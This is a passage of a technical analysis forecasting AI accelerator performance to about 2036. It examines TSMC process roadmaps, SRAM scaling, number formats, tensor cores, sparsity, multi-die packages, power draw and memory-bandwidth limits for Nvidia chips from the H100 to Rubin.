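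If AI did overcome these delays, chips would also approach their physical limits sooner. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that conventional chips can become about 130 times as efficient as Rubin at 16 bits. At 2.7x a year, they would reach that limit in about five years. Growth would then be much slower after about 2031, unless a different kind of computing was ready by then.

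## How much further transistors can improve

Chipmakers plan years ahead, so transistors are easier to forecast than most other sources of improvement. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, has announced its processes up to 2029. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume. Any transistor that AI chips use in high volume before about 2032 is therefore probably already in development.

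### How a transistor switches

In a transistor, current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A very thin insulator separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. In an n-type transistor, a positive voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel and turns the transistor on. A p-type transistor works the other way round. Digital circuits use the two types in pairs, with one off whenever the other is on, so little current flows except during switching.

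Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor made it both faster and more efficient. It also made it cheaper, because

cost per transistor = cost of a finished wafer / (working chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. As long as the cost of processing it rose only slowly, fitting twice as many transistors on it nearly halved the cost of each one.

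When Dennard scaling ended, chip designers could no longer get the full gains in speed and power efficiency together. TSMC now describes each new process as faster at the same power or less power-hungry at the same speed. A designer can choose one of these gains or take some of each.

Very short channels also leak, because the drain's electric field reaches under the gate and keeps the channel partly open. The raised fins that solved the leakage problem of the 2000s let the gate cover the channel on three sides. In the newest transistors, the gate surrounds the channel on all four sides.

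### Four changes to the transistor and its wiring

**Nanosheets.** According to TechSpot, the channel in a gate-all-around transistor is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. This gives the gate more control over the channel, so engineers can shorten the channel or lower the voltage without as much leakage. TSMC started volume production of its first nanosheet process, N2, in the last quarter of 2025. According to TSMC's *Logic*, N2 is 15% faster than the previous 3 nm process at the same power, or uses 30% less power at the same speed. It also fits over 15% more circuitry into the same area of a typical chip.

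Chips have traditionally carried power and signals through the same layers of wiring above the transistors. As wires shrink, their resistance rises, so they waste more voltage, and the power lines take up space that signal wires could use. Moving the power lines to the back of the wafer eases both problems. Intel already does this in its 18A process, and Samsung plans to follow in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電 A16 製程將量產 法人預期這幾檔供應鏈可望受惠*, a Taiwanese news report.

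TSMC will introduce its version in a process named A16. It expects A16 to run 8% to 10% faster than N2P, an improved N2, or use 15% to 20% less power, with up to 10% more density. TSMC says A16 will be ready for production in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* puts high-volume manufacturing in 2027. The dates are compatible because volume depends on when customers have products to make. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* notes that the change also creates new design problems, and not everyone needs it. At TSMC's October 2026 investor conference, an analyst asked whether scarce electricity would push customers to adopt it sooner. According to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, Wei said no and added that some AI accelerators might use it but phones such as the iPhone would not.

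**High-NA lithography.** Factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The narrowest line they can print in a dense pattern is roughly

k₁ · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ depends on the rest of the printing process. The wavelength is 13.5 nm. Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33, and High-NA machines have 0.55. With k₁ at 0.3, the limit falls from about 12 nm to about 7 nm. The drawback for AI is that a High-NA machine prints only half the usual area in one exposure, about 430 square millimetres. A die as large as the H100's would need two exposures joined precisely together, or designers would have to split it into smaller dies.

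TSMC doesn't need High-NA lithography machines for A14, its 1.4 nm-class process due in 2028, according to All About Industries' *TSMC Announces A14 Manufacturing Process for 2028*. IBM (2026) and the equipment maker Lam Research are developing High-NA techniques for processes below 1 nm. The machines therefore look more important for the 2030s than for the next few years.

**Stacked transistors.** An n-type and a p-type transistor normally sit side by side. Stacking one on top of the other, in a design called a complementary FET (CFET), could save up to half the area. In June 2026, IBM announced a stacked design called nanostack (IBM 2026). Engineers make it by bonding two wafers together with a thin insulating layer between them, so each type of transistor can use the material that suits it. TechInsights' *IBM’s NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* says the design has obvious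 electrical and manufacturing advantages and identifies the bonding layer as the critical difference.

IBM says the technology packs nearly twice as many transistors into the same area as its 2 nm chip of 2021, and projects up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency. So far, IBM has demonstrated only that the bonding works, that each layer can have its own channel material, and that an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, switches as expected. It thinks the technology could reach production in as little as five years, and according to ServeTheHome, the company hopes to license the design to chip manufacturers.

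IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* estimates that an AI accelerator built on this node could perform 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times as many as the 1,500 trillion of "today's popular AI accelerators". Twice the density and 1.5 times the speed would give only three times the performance of a 2 nm chip. Some of the rest of the gain may come from comparing it with chips made on older processes. Rubin already reaches 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, so IBM's absolute figure is little help in predicting how fast the leading chips of the 2030s will be.

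### How much TSMC's processes add to chip speed

The table follows TSMC's main line of processes from N5, its 5 nm process of 2020, to A14. The figures for N3E, an improved 3 nm process, come from TSMC's overview of its mobile technologies. The density figure for N2 is TSMC's figure for N2P, which has the same design rules as N2. For A14, the speed and power figures are Wei's estimates from July 2026, and the logic density is from TSMC's announcement of the process (TSMC, 2025). A 30% cut in power at the same speed means 1.43 times as many operations per joule.

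| Step | Logic density | Speed at the same power | Operations per joule at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 (2020) to N3E | 1.6x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| N3E to N2 (late 2025) | 1.2x | 1.15x | 1.4x |
| N2 to A14 (2028) | 1.2x | 1.10–1.15x | 1.3–1.4x |
| N5 to A14 | 2.3x | 1.5–1.6x | 2.7–2.9x |
| Average per year | 11% | 5–6% | 13–14% |

A16 isn't in the table because it is a branch of the N2 family that A14 does not build on, so multiplying their gains would be a mistake. A16 is 13% to 16% faster than plain N2 at the same power, about as fast as A14, but A14 is denser. TSMC (2026) plans to combine the two improvements in 2029 with A12, a version of A14 that receives power from the back of the chip.

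These rates are all well below the 36% a year at which the speed of whole chips has grown. Suppose a designer fills a die of fixed size with the new transistors. If the clock speed stays the same, the die becomes 2.3 times as fast between N5 and A14, a gain of 11% a year, and uses about a fifth less power. If each transistor instead uses as much power as before and runs faster, the die becomes about 3.6 times as fast, a gain of 17% to 18% a year, but draws 2.3 times as much power. On a logarithmic scale, better transistors therefore provide between a third and just over half of the growth needed for 36% a year. The rest has to come from design, number formats and larger packages.

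The process figures for energy efficiency are close to the 13% annual improvement that Nvidia appears to have achieved at 16-bit precision since the H100.

The contribution from transistors is also shrinking. Between N5 and N2, the same calculation gives 13% a year at an unchanged clock speed and 20% at most. Between N2 and A14, the figures are 7% and 13%. The decline looks steeper over a longer period, since TSMC's 7 nm process came about three years after its 16 nm process and had three times the logic density. This is better evidence of a falling rate than the five Nvidia chips examined earlier, because process gains don't depend on how a designer divides silicon between number formats.

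The figures are the manufacturer's own, and those for A14 are targets. Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, a report on a TSMC workshop, gives somewhat different figures for A14, which it says is 14% faster than N2P or uses 23% less power, and is 22% to 25% denser depending on the measure. TSMC also expects the energy efficiency of logic circuits for high-performance chips to rise 2.3x from N3P to A12. That is around 18% a year over roughly five years, but it includes gains from better circuit design as well as from the process.

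A14 itself seems likely to arrive on time. In July 2026, TSMC's internal test chips reached close to 90% of the intended transistor performance, and close to 90% of its test memories worked. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that in October, Wei again scheduled trial production for 2027 and mass production for 2028.

### Why on-chip memory has shrunk so little

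On-chip SRAM, where processors keep the data they need most often, has improved much more slowly than logic. According to Hardwareluxx, SRAM density rose 6% from N5 to N3E and another 11% from N3E to N2. The total gain was 18% in more than five years, or about 3% a year, while logic density nearly doubled.

An SRAM cell usually stores one bit with six transistors. Four of them form two inverters that hold each other's state, and the other two connect the cell to the wires that read and write it. If the two halves of the cell don't match closely enough, reading the bit can flip it. Smaller transistors vary more, because the random placement of a few atoms affects each one more. A large chip has hundreds of millions of cells, and nearly all of them must work, so designers can't simply make the transistors as small as the factory could print.

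SRAM also could not benefit from some of the techniques that kept logic shrinking. Designers have made logic circuits more compact by using fewer fins per transistor and fewer wires per circuit. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor, so designers could not shrink them by removing fins.

The supporting circuits around the memory cells leave some room for improvement. In N2, a cell covers 0.021 square micrometres, according to TSMC's *Memory*. A square millimetre filled only with cells would therefore hold about 48 million bits, but TSMC achieves 38 million. The company credits the 10% improvement over its previous process to adjusting the circuit design and the manufacturing process together.

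Slow progress in SRAM holds back the density of the whole chip. TSMC's figures for "chip density" assume a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. If analogue circuits don't shrink at all, the step from N5 to N3E gives

1 / (0.5/1.6 + 0.3/1.06 + 0.2) ≈ 1.26

so a 60% gain in logic density becomes 26% for the chip. An AI chip with more logic and less analogue circuitry would do better, but the calculations above, which use logic density, still overstate what it would gain.

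TSMC plans to increase SRAM density by 28% with A14, to about 48 million bits per square millimetre. That is a larger increase than in the two previous steps combined. If it succeeds, SRAM density will have grown about 5% a year from 2020 to 2028, roughly half as fast as logic. IBM reports "40 percent scaling" of SRAM with nanostack, which could mean 1.4 times the density or, if cells take up 40% less area, nearly 1.7 times. Either would be a large gain after years of small ones, but both depend on stacked transistors reaching production. TSMC's roadmap also includes stacked SRAM for A14 from 2029, which adds memory without making the cells smaller.

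### Roadmaps for the 2030s

The 2022 edition of the IRDS, the industry forecast, stated that "ground rule scaling is expected to slow down and saturate around 2028", as Epoch AI noted in its plateau model. Ground rules are the smallest sizes and spacings that a process allows. IRDS chair Paolo Gargini expected lithography to reach its limits around 2029, according to Asterisk.

As predicted, transistor scaling has slowed, with steps that are smaller and take longer. If A14's 20% gain in density came entirely from smaller features, lengths would shrink by about 9%, compared with roughly 30% per generation in the era of Dennard scaling. The prediction that scaling would saturate in 2028 looks too early. TSMC plans to follow A14 in 2029 with A13, an optical shrink that reduces dimensions by 3% and area by about 6%. The IRDS itself now expects the wire spacing it had forecast for 2028 to arrive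 in 2033.

IBM is more optimistic and projects at least another decade of scaling, with nanostack arriving after the 1.4 nm and 1 nm process classes. That order makes 2031 look early for nanostack production. If successors and rivals to TSMC's A14 keep the recent spacing of about three years between full generations, the 1 nm class would arrive around 2031 and the next one around 2034. TSMC estimates that a technology takes five to seven years to go from development to high volume, so one with a working inverter in 2026 would reach high volume in 2031 at the earliest.

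Earlier promises of this kind are a reason for caution. Asterisk reported in 2023 that Intel had announced new materials that promised a tenfold increase in transistor density by 2030, but TSMC's plans from N3E to A13 would multiply density by only about 1.5 by 2029.

These plans still allow a rough estimate of what transistors could contribute by 2036, starting from the 3 nm generation that Nvidia uses for Rubin. If N2 and A14 are followed by two more generations, each 20% denser than the last, logic density without stacking would be about 2.1 times today's. With stacking, it would be about 2.4 times today's if IBM's 2 nm chip is about as dense as TSMC's N2. Faster switching could raise the gain in speed to about 4x for the same area of silicon, but would more than double its power use.

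Transistors would therefore make a die two to four times as fast in ten years, or 8% to 15% a year. Other improvements would have to contribute another 1.3x to 2.6x to reach the 5.3x of the slowing path, or 5x to 10x to match the constant-rate path. Stacking affects this comparison less than might be expected of a new technique, because doubling N2's density by about 2033 is a gain of roughly 10% a year, a little faster than the step to A14 but slower than the pace before N2.

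### Whether transistors are still getting cheaper

The claim that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28 nm node, comes from the consultancy International Business Strategies, which estimates that the cost has risen since. Its figure for 3 nm is $2.16, but Asterisk, which published the estimates in 2023, doesn't say how many transistors that covers. The number must be large, because a single chip has billions. Without knowing it, or whether the estimate includes design and the manufacturer's profit as well as manufacturing, nobody can check the figure against the price of an actual wafer.

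TSMC's density figures suggest that the claim may not hold for every kind of transistor. Its 7 nm process fits three times as much logic into the same area as its 16 nm process. Logic transistors therefore became cheaper at that step, unless a finished 7 nm wafer cost at least three times as much or far fewer of its chips worked. The claim is much easier to believe for SRAM. SRAM density rose only about 18% from N5 to N2, so any larger rise in wafer cost would have made each bit of memory more expensive. The average cost per transistor across a whole chip can therefore rise or fall depending on how much memory the chip contains.

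The price of a transistor also depends on the manufacturer's margin. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so its production costs were about a third of what customers paid. If competition reduced that margin, buyers could pay considerably less per transistor even if manufacturing did not improve. If the margin grew, prices could rise while production costs fell.

The next step, A14, will fit about 20% more transistors onto a typical chip than N2, so each transistor will become more expensive if an A14 wafer costs over 20% more than an N2 wafer and the same share of chips work. Buyers may still want A14 transistors because they use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. More expensive transistors would not stop individual chips from getting faster, but they would make it harder to keep adding silicon to each package without raising its price.

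## How much is left in number formats, chip design and larger packages

Better transistors could make a die two to four times as fast by 2036, so the rest of the growth has to come from other improvements. Such improvements supplied most of the past growth, according to Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), he calculated that Nvidia's chips had become about 1,000 times as fast at AI inference in ten years. He attributed 16x to smaller number formats, 12.5x to complex instructions (mainly those that run tensor cores), 2.5x to the manufacturing process and 2x to sparsity. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he extended the comparison to the B200, for a total of about 5,000x in twelve years. He raised the factors for formats and the process to 32x and 3x, and added 2x for the second die.

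### Checking the thousandfold gain

Dally compares the peak speed of Nvidia's 2012 K20X in 32-bit arithmetic with that of the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. The table breaks the same gain into steps, using speeds from Epoch AI and Nvidia's H100 data sheet.

| Chip and arithmetic | Trillion operations per second | Gain on previous row |
|---|---|---|
| K20X, ordinary 32-bit units | 3.9 | |
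| H100, ordinary 32-bit units | 67 | 17x |
| H100, ordinary 16-bit arithmetic | 130 | 1.9x |
| H100, 16-bit tensor cores | 990 | 7.6x |
| H100, 8-bit tensor cores | 1,979 | 2x |
| The same, with sparsity | 3,958 | 2x |

A program that used only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would gain at most 17x from the newer chip. Smaller formats contribute about 4x in this breakdown, compared with 16x in Dally's. The Next Platform (2023) divided the same total into 4x from precision, 2.5x from the process and clock speed, and about 100x from chip architecture.

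The factors differ because Dally bases his largely on energy. He explained in a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026) that he measured the process factor by performance per watt. For formats, he reasoned that halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to a quarter, so going from 32 bits to 8 gives a 16x gain. But the H100's speed only doubles with each halving of the bits.

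The product of his factors is also too large if they are read as energy savings. He puts the efficiency gain from the K20X to the B200 at 1,250x, a quarter of the speed gain, which means the B200 draws about four times as much power. Without the second die, his factors multiply to 2,400x, nearly twice that efficiency gain.

Both breakdowns still support Dally's main point. On a logarithmic scale, number formats, tensor cores and sparsity account for about 60% of the gain in the table and nearly 90% in his version. To maintain the old rate of progress, designers would have to extend these three techniques or find others as good.

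Users also need good software to get near a chip's peak speed. Dally reported that the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast on the MLPerf training benchmarks as the A100 was when Nvidia first submitted it. Better software alone had since made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as in that first submission. If both maximum gains came from the same test, the new hardware contributed about 2.7x, a little less than the 3.2x rise in peak 16-bit speed.

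### Number formats

Using fewer bits per number makes a chip faster in two ways. A set of 64 wires can carry four 16-bit numbers or eight 8-bit numbers at a time, so halving the bits delivers twice as many numbers to the arithmetic units. The units also shrink. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter.

Using shorter numbers saves less energy in addition than in multiplication. In the figures Dally uses for an old 45 nm process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and an addition takes 0.9. At 16 bits, they take 1.1 and 0.4. A multiplication followed by an addition therefore becomes about three times as efficient, rather than four times.

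Halving the number of bits in each number doubles a chip's speed if the designer keeps the same wires and splits them among the smaller numbers. A larger gain requires more wires and multipliers. Nvidia appears to have added these in Rubin, which is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

Very small formats need extra techniques, such as clipping, to stay accurate. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Spreading the 16 values evenly over the full range leaves only about four for most of the weights. Clipping changes the few weights beyond ±0.2 to the nearer of those two limits, so all 16 values can cover the smaller range, with gaps a quarter as wide. This increases the error on the clipped weights, so the best clipping point balances that error against the finer spacing for the rest.

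Nvidia also gives small groups of numbers their own scale. In its NVFP4 format, every sixteen 4-bit numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits. According to Dally, clipping makes 4-bit numbers almost as accurate as 6-bit ones, and scaling small groups adds roughly another bit of accuracy. In a 2023 conference talk that The Next Platform reported on, he said accuracy would "drop precipitously" if a model went from 8 bits to 4 without such methods.

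Training is harder than inference in 4-bit formats because it changes the weights in small steps. If a weight has only 16 possible values, rounding would erase most of these steps. Developers can avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights and using the 4-bit format only for multiplication. NVIDIA lists a dense 4-bit training speed of 35,000 trillion operations a second for Rubin, and projects that training a large model in a month would take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs. This speed projection doesn't show that a model trained at 4 bits would be as good as one trained at 8 or 16.

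Epoch AI judged in November 2026 that most of the easy gains from lower precision were gone, with little or no room to go below today's formats. Dally sees more room, saying in his 2026 lecture that designers could go "quite a bit less than four bits" and hinting at unannounced features in future GPUs. He also mentioned arithmetic coding, which can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. But this mainly saves storage and data movement, because a chip normally has to decode the numbers before multiplying them.

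Even if Dally is right, the remaining gain is limited. Going from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1 would make chips 4x as fast if each halving doubled their speed. Chips improving at 36% a year would gain that much in four and a half years. Data movement would fall by less than 4x because the scale factors have to be moved too. With an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, each 1-bit number would take up 1.5 bits, a third of the 4.5 bits an NVFP4 number takes up.

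Designers could also change how the bits represent a number. A logarithmic format stores only the exponent, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, which takes much simpler circuitry. At 4 bits its largest rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format and 33% for integers. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder because the chip has to convert them first, but it can do fewer conversions by sorting the products into a few groups, adding up each group and converting only the totals. Dally says the format has had little commercial success because floating-point numbers are almost as good.

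### Tensor cores and more specialised chips

Before a GPU does any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules on the 45 nm process, however much arithmetic the instruction does. Large instructions save so much energy because they do more arithmetic for the same overhead, as the table shows.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic energy | Total energy | Energy per operation |
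|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Tensor-core multiplication of two 4 × 4 grids | 128 | 110 pJ | 140 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

Energy per operation falls about 14-fold from the first row to the last, close to Dally's factor of 12.5 for complex instructions. Designers can't repeat this gain. Dally puts the overhead in current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would make them only about 12% more efficient.

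This also limits what less programmable chips could gain. A fixed-model chip, built to run only one neural network, needs hardly any instructions. Building the weights into its circuits could save more, because the chip would never have to fetch them. But its owner would need a new chip for each new model. Dally's example of the risk is DeepSeek V3, which used a new method of attention (the step in which a language model relates words to one another). A chip hardwired for the older method could not have taken full advantage of the new one.

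Nvidia's researchers measured 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule on a specialised test chip made on a 5 nm process, about ten times the H100's 8-bit figure. The chip ran at 0.46 volts, and half of its input values were zero. Rubin reaches about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule if it draws 1,800 watts, about a fifth of the test chip's figure.

Much of that gap comes from the test chip running slowly. Its clock ranges from 152 million to 1.76 billion cycles a second, and the lowest voltage presumably goes with the lowest speed. At that speed, enough copies to fill an 800-square-millimetre die would perform about 1,600 trillion operations a second, compared with 17,500 trillion for each of Rubin's dies. The test chip also covers only 0.153 square millimetres and leaves out the main memory and most of the communication circuits that a full GPU needs. It is therefore weak evidence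 that a leading chip could become five times as fast at the same power, though it is good evidence that designers can make AI arithmetic more efficient.

More efficient arithmetic reduces only the share of a chip's energy that goes to arithmetic. In one of Nvidia's experimental accelerators, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and the rest went mostly to moving and storing data. If arithmetic used no energy and nothing else changed, the accelerator would be 1.9 times as efficient.

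### Sparsity

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can remove them with little loss of accuracy. But the remaining weights lie in irregular places, and fast hardware depends on a regular flow of numbers. Nvidia's solution, introduced with the A100, is to allow at most two non-zero weights in every group of four.

Suppose four neighbouring weights are 0.9, 0.1, −0.7 and 0.05. The developer sets the second and fourth to zero and retrains the network so that the other weights make up for the loss. The chip stores 0.9 and −0.7 with their positions, picks out the two matching inputs and does two multiplications instead of four. This doubles the peak speed, but only for models pruned this way.

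Sparsity gives a smaller speedup on newer chips because Nvidia has raised their dense speed by much more than their sparse speed. According to Nvidia, sparsity makes a B200 twice as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, but a B300, a version of Blackwell Ultra, only 1.33 times as fast. The factor is 1.43 on Rubin.

In a 2023 article that StatNano (2023) republished, Dally said future chips could remove a larger share of the weights and also skip zeros in the activations, the numbers that pass through the network. Keeping one of every four weights, instead of two, could double the speed again if models stayed accurate. Activations are harder to handle because they change with every input. One of Nvidia's earlier designs multiplied all the non-zero weights by all the non-zero activations and sorted out the results afterwards. The sorting added so much overhead that Dally now calls the design almost exactly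 the wrong approach.

In 2024, Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times as efficient, but he gave no date. If that took ten years, the gain would average 26% a year. A little more than half of it could come from shrinking numbers from 8 bits to 2. At a fixed format and without sparsity, chips would gain only from better data movement.

### Larger packages

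Standard EUV lithography machines can print at most about 860 square millimetres in one exposure, an area called the reticle limit. The H100's die already measures 814 square millimetres, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, so Nvidia could not make the next chip much larger without using more than one die.

Signals between dies travel farther and use more energy than signals within one, but splitting a chip into several dies works well if the connection between them is fast enough. The B200's two dies exchange data at 10 terabytes a second, faster than the 8 terabytes a second the package can read from its memory, so the connection is not an obvious bottleneck.

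That speed is a reasonable test of whether a package still counts as one chip. The B200 communicates with other GPUs at only 1.8 terabytes a second, less than a quarter of its memory speed, so programmers have to divide a model carefully between packages. By this test, a two-die package is one chip but a rack of 72 packages isn't, although Nvidia's slides describe a multi-GPU server as "One Big GPU". Dally, however, said Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" by calling even two dies one GPU, and he puts the real gain per GPU since 2012 at 2,500x.

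Makers of wafer-scale chips, such as Cerebras, take the idea further by connecting the neighbouring exposures on a wafer and keeping the wafer in one piece. The largest square that fits on a standard 300 mm wafer covers 45,000 square millimetres, or 55 times the area of the H100's die. After making that increase once, a company would have to rely on better transistors and designs for further gains, unless it stacked wafers or joined several together.

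### What has driven progress since the H100

Speed per package equals the number of dies, times the power per die, times the operations per joule. The next table splits the gains from the H100 to the B200 and Rubin into these three factors. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists the B200's maximum power as 1,000 watts, and the Rubin figures again use an assumed 1,800 watts.

| | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin | H100 to Rubin |
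|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dies | 2x | 1x | 2x |
| Power per die | 0.7x | 1.8x | 1.3x |
| 16-bit operations per joule | 1.6x | 1.0x | 1.6x |
| **16-bit speed per package** | **2.3x** | **1.8x** | **4.0x** |
| 8-bit operations per joule | 1.6x | 2.2x | 3.4x |
| **8-bit speed per package** | **2.3x** | **3.9x** | **8.8x** |

At 16 bits, all of the speed gain from the B200 to Rubin came from drawing more power. Rubin is about 7% more efficient than the GB200, which reaches 2,500 trillion operations a second on 1,200 watts, but that gain disappears if Rubin needs more than 1,800 watts to reach its listed speed. AgentWiki, an unofficial reference site, lists a second power setting for Rubin of about 2,300 watts.

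Transistor counts lead to a similar result. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, according to Exxact's *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments*. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives 336 billion for Rubin. Rubin therefore has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 and 4.0 times its 16-bit speed, so speed per transistor has not improved at 16 bits since 2022. At 8 bits it has doubled, and all of that gain came with Rubin.

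Nvidia made some of its recent gains by cutting back other arithmetic. Between the eight-GPU versions of the B200 and B300, dense 4-bit speed rose from 72,000 to 108,000 trillion operations a second, while 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point speeds stayed the same. But 8-bit integer speed fell from 72,000 to 3,000, and 64-bit speed fell from 296 to 10. Rubin is similarly slow with 8-bit integers, at 250 trillion operations a second per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*.

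Designers can repeat this only while there is something left to cut. Rubin's 16-bit tensor cores could be next if AI training moves fully to smaller formats. A chip without them could be faster at 4 bits but slower at 16, and measuring speed only at 16 bits would then miss an improvement that AI developers use. Anyone comparing chips in 2036 should therefore use a format that leading chips have treated as important throughout the decade. At the moment, 8-bit floating point looks safer than 16-bit.

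### The next packages and the power they need

At its 2025 developer conference, Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027. It would have four dies and perform 100,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, twice Rubin's sparse figure. The entire gain would come from doubling the number of dies. Nvidia also scheduled the following generation, Feynman, for 2028 but did not give its speed.

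Nvidia may have cancelled the four-die package because of technical problems, according to unofficial reports cited in HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. If Nvidia instead sold the same dies in pairs, speed per package would not rise, although twice as many packages would provide about the same computing power as the four-die version. A forecast of speed per package could therefore fail even if the silicon improved on schedule, so speed per die is also worth tracking.

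Larger packages also concentrate more heat. A package with four dies, each using as much power as one of Rubin's, would draw 3,600 watts. Water that warms by 10°C as it passes through must flow at 2.6 litres a minute to carry away 1,800 watts and at 5.2 litres a minute to carry away 3,600. NVIDIA allows the coolant for its Rubin rack to enter at 45°C, which reduces the need for refrigeration but leaves a smaller temperature difference between the chip and the coolant to draw heat out.

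Power draw would grow much faster on the constant-rate path than on the slowing path. If 16-bit efficiency keeps improving by 13% a year, its average rate from the H100 to Rubin, chips would perform about 3.4 times as many operations per joule by 2036. A package would then draw about 2,800 watts on the slowing path, not far above Rubin's higher setting, and about 11,500 watts on the constant-rate path. If efficiency improved by only 8% a year, the figures would be about 4,400 and 18,000 watts.

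Engineers may well be able to cool packages that draw more power, but such packages would bring little gain to a data centre with a fixed power supply. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. If a new package were twice as fast and drew twice the power, the site could hold only about half as many. The site's owner would save some space and wiring, and models would run across fewer packages, but the site's total computing speed would stay roughly the same.

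## Whether memory and data movement will hold chips back

Extra arithmetic units help only if the chip can supply them with data fast enough. According to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, low memory bandwidth can significantly limit the performance of a chip with high advertised FLOP/s.

### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate this effect with the roofline rule:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

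Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. Operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations a program does on each byte it reads.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, with 180 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. To reach its peak speed, the chip therefore has to do 1,125 operations for every byte it reads from memory.

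A language model generates one token at a time. For each token the chip has to read the weights again, because its on-chip memory is far too small to hold them. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for every token, at 4.5 bits each. These weights take up 56 gigabytes, which a B200 takes 7 milliseconds to read. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, and the chip could do all 200 billion operations in 0.02 milliseconds. The chip can therefore generate at most 142 tokens a second, with its arithmetic units in use 0.3% of the time. Its output would double if its memory bandwidth did, but a higher peak speed would make almost no difference.

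SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* makes the same calculation for GLM-5, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. A server with eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second, and each token requires reading about 21 gigabytes, so the limit is 3,047 tokens a second.

Companies get more from their chips by serving many users together, because the chip then reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token. The table shows the result for the model with 100 billion weights.

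| Users served together | Operations per byte | Share of peak speed | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.3% | 142 | 142 |
| 64 | 228 | 20% | 142 | 9,100 |
| 316 | 1,125 | 100% | 142 | 45,000 |
| 632 | 2,250 | 100% | 71 | 45,000 |

Training also handles many tokens at once, as does reading a user's prompt, so peak speed matters more for those tasks.

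The table leaves out the data stored for users' conversations. A model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and each conversation needs its own. If each cache takes up 2 gigabytes, the B200 has room for about 60 of them beside the weights. It also has to read all 60 each time it adds one token to every conversation, which cuts the total to about 2,700 tokens a second. The arithmetic on the weights then uses only 6% of the chip's peak speed.

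Memory capacity can limit a chip as much as bandwidth does. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) compares AI agents' workloads on both measures and finds that the computation they need per byte varies widely. SemiAnalysis notes that long agent conversations can fill the HBM, so operators have to move some caches to slower memory.

Nvidia's H200 shows how much memory alone can improve a chip. It uses the same die as the H100 but has 1.4 times the memory bandwidth and 1.8 times the capacity. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 runs Llama 70B up to 1.9 times as fast. At 8 bits each, the model's 70 billion weights would fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, so the H200 would have about seven times as much room for caches.

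### How fast memory and links have improved

The next table compares three of Nvidia's leading chips, using the company's figures. Rubin's bandwidth is the figure Nvidia announced in January 2026, and the V100's capacity is for the original version.

| | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Yearly growth since V100 | Yearly growth since H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes/s | 0.9 | 3.35 | 22 | 43% | 64% |
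| Memory capacity, gigabytes | 16 | 80 | 288 | 38% | 40% |
| Links to other GPUs, terabytes/s | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 32% | 44% |
| 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 120 | 990 | 4,000 | 48% | 44% |
| 8-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | – | 1,979 | 17,500 | – | 78% |

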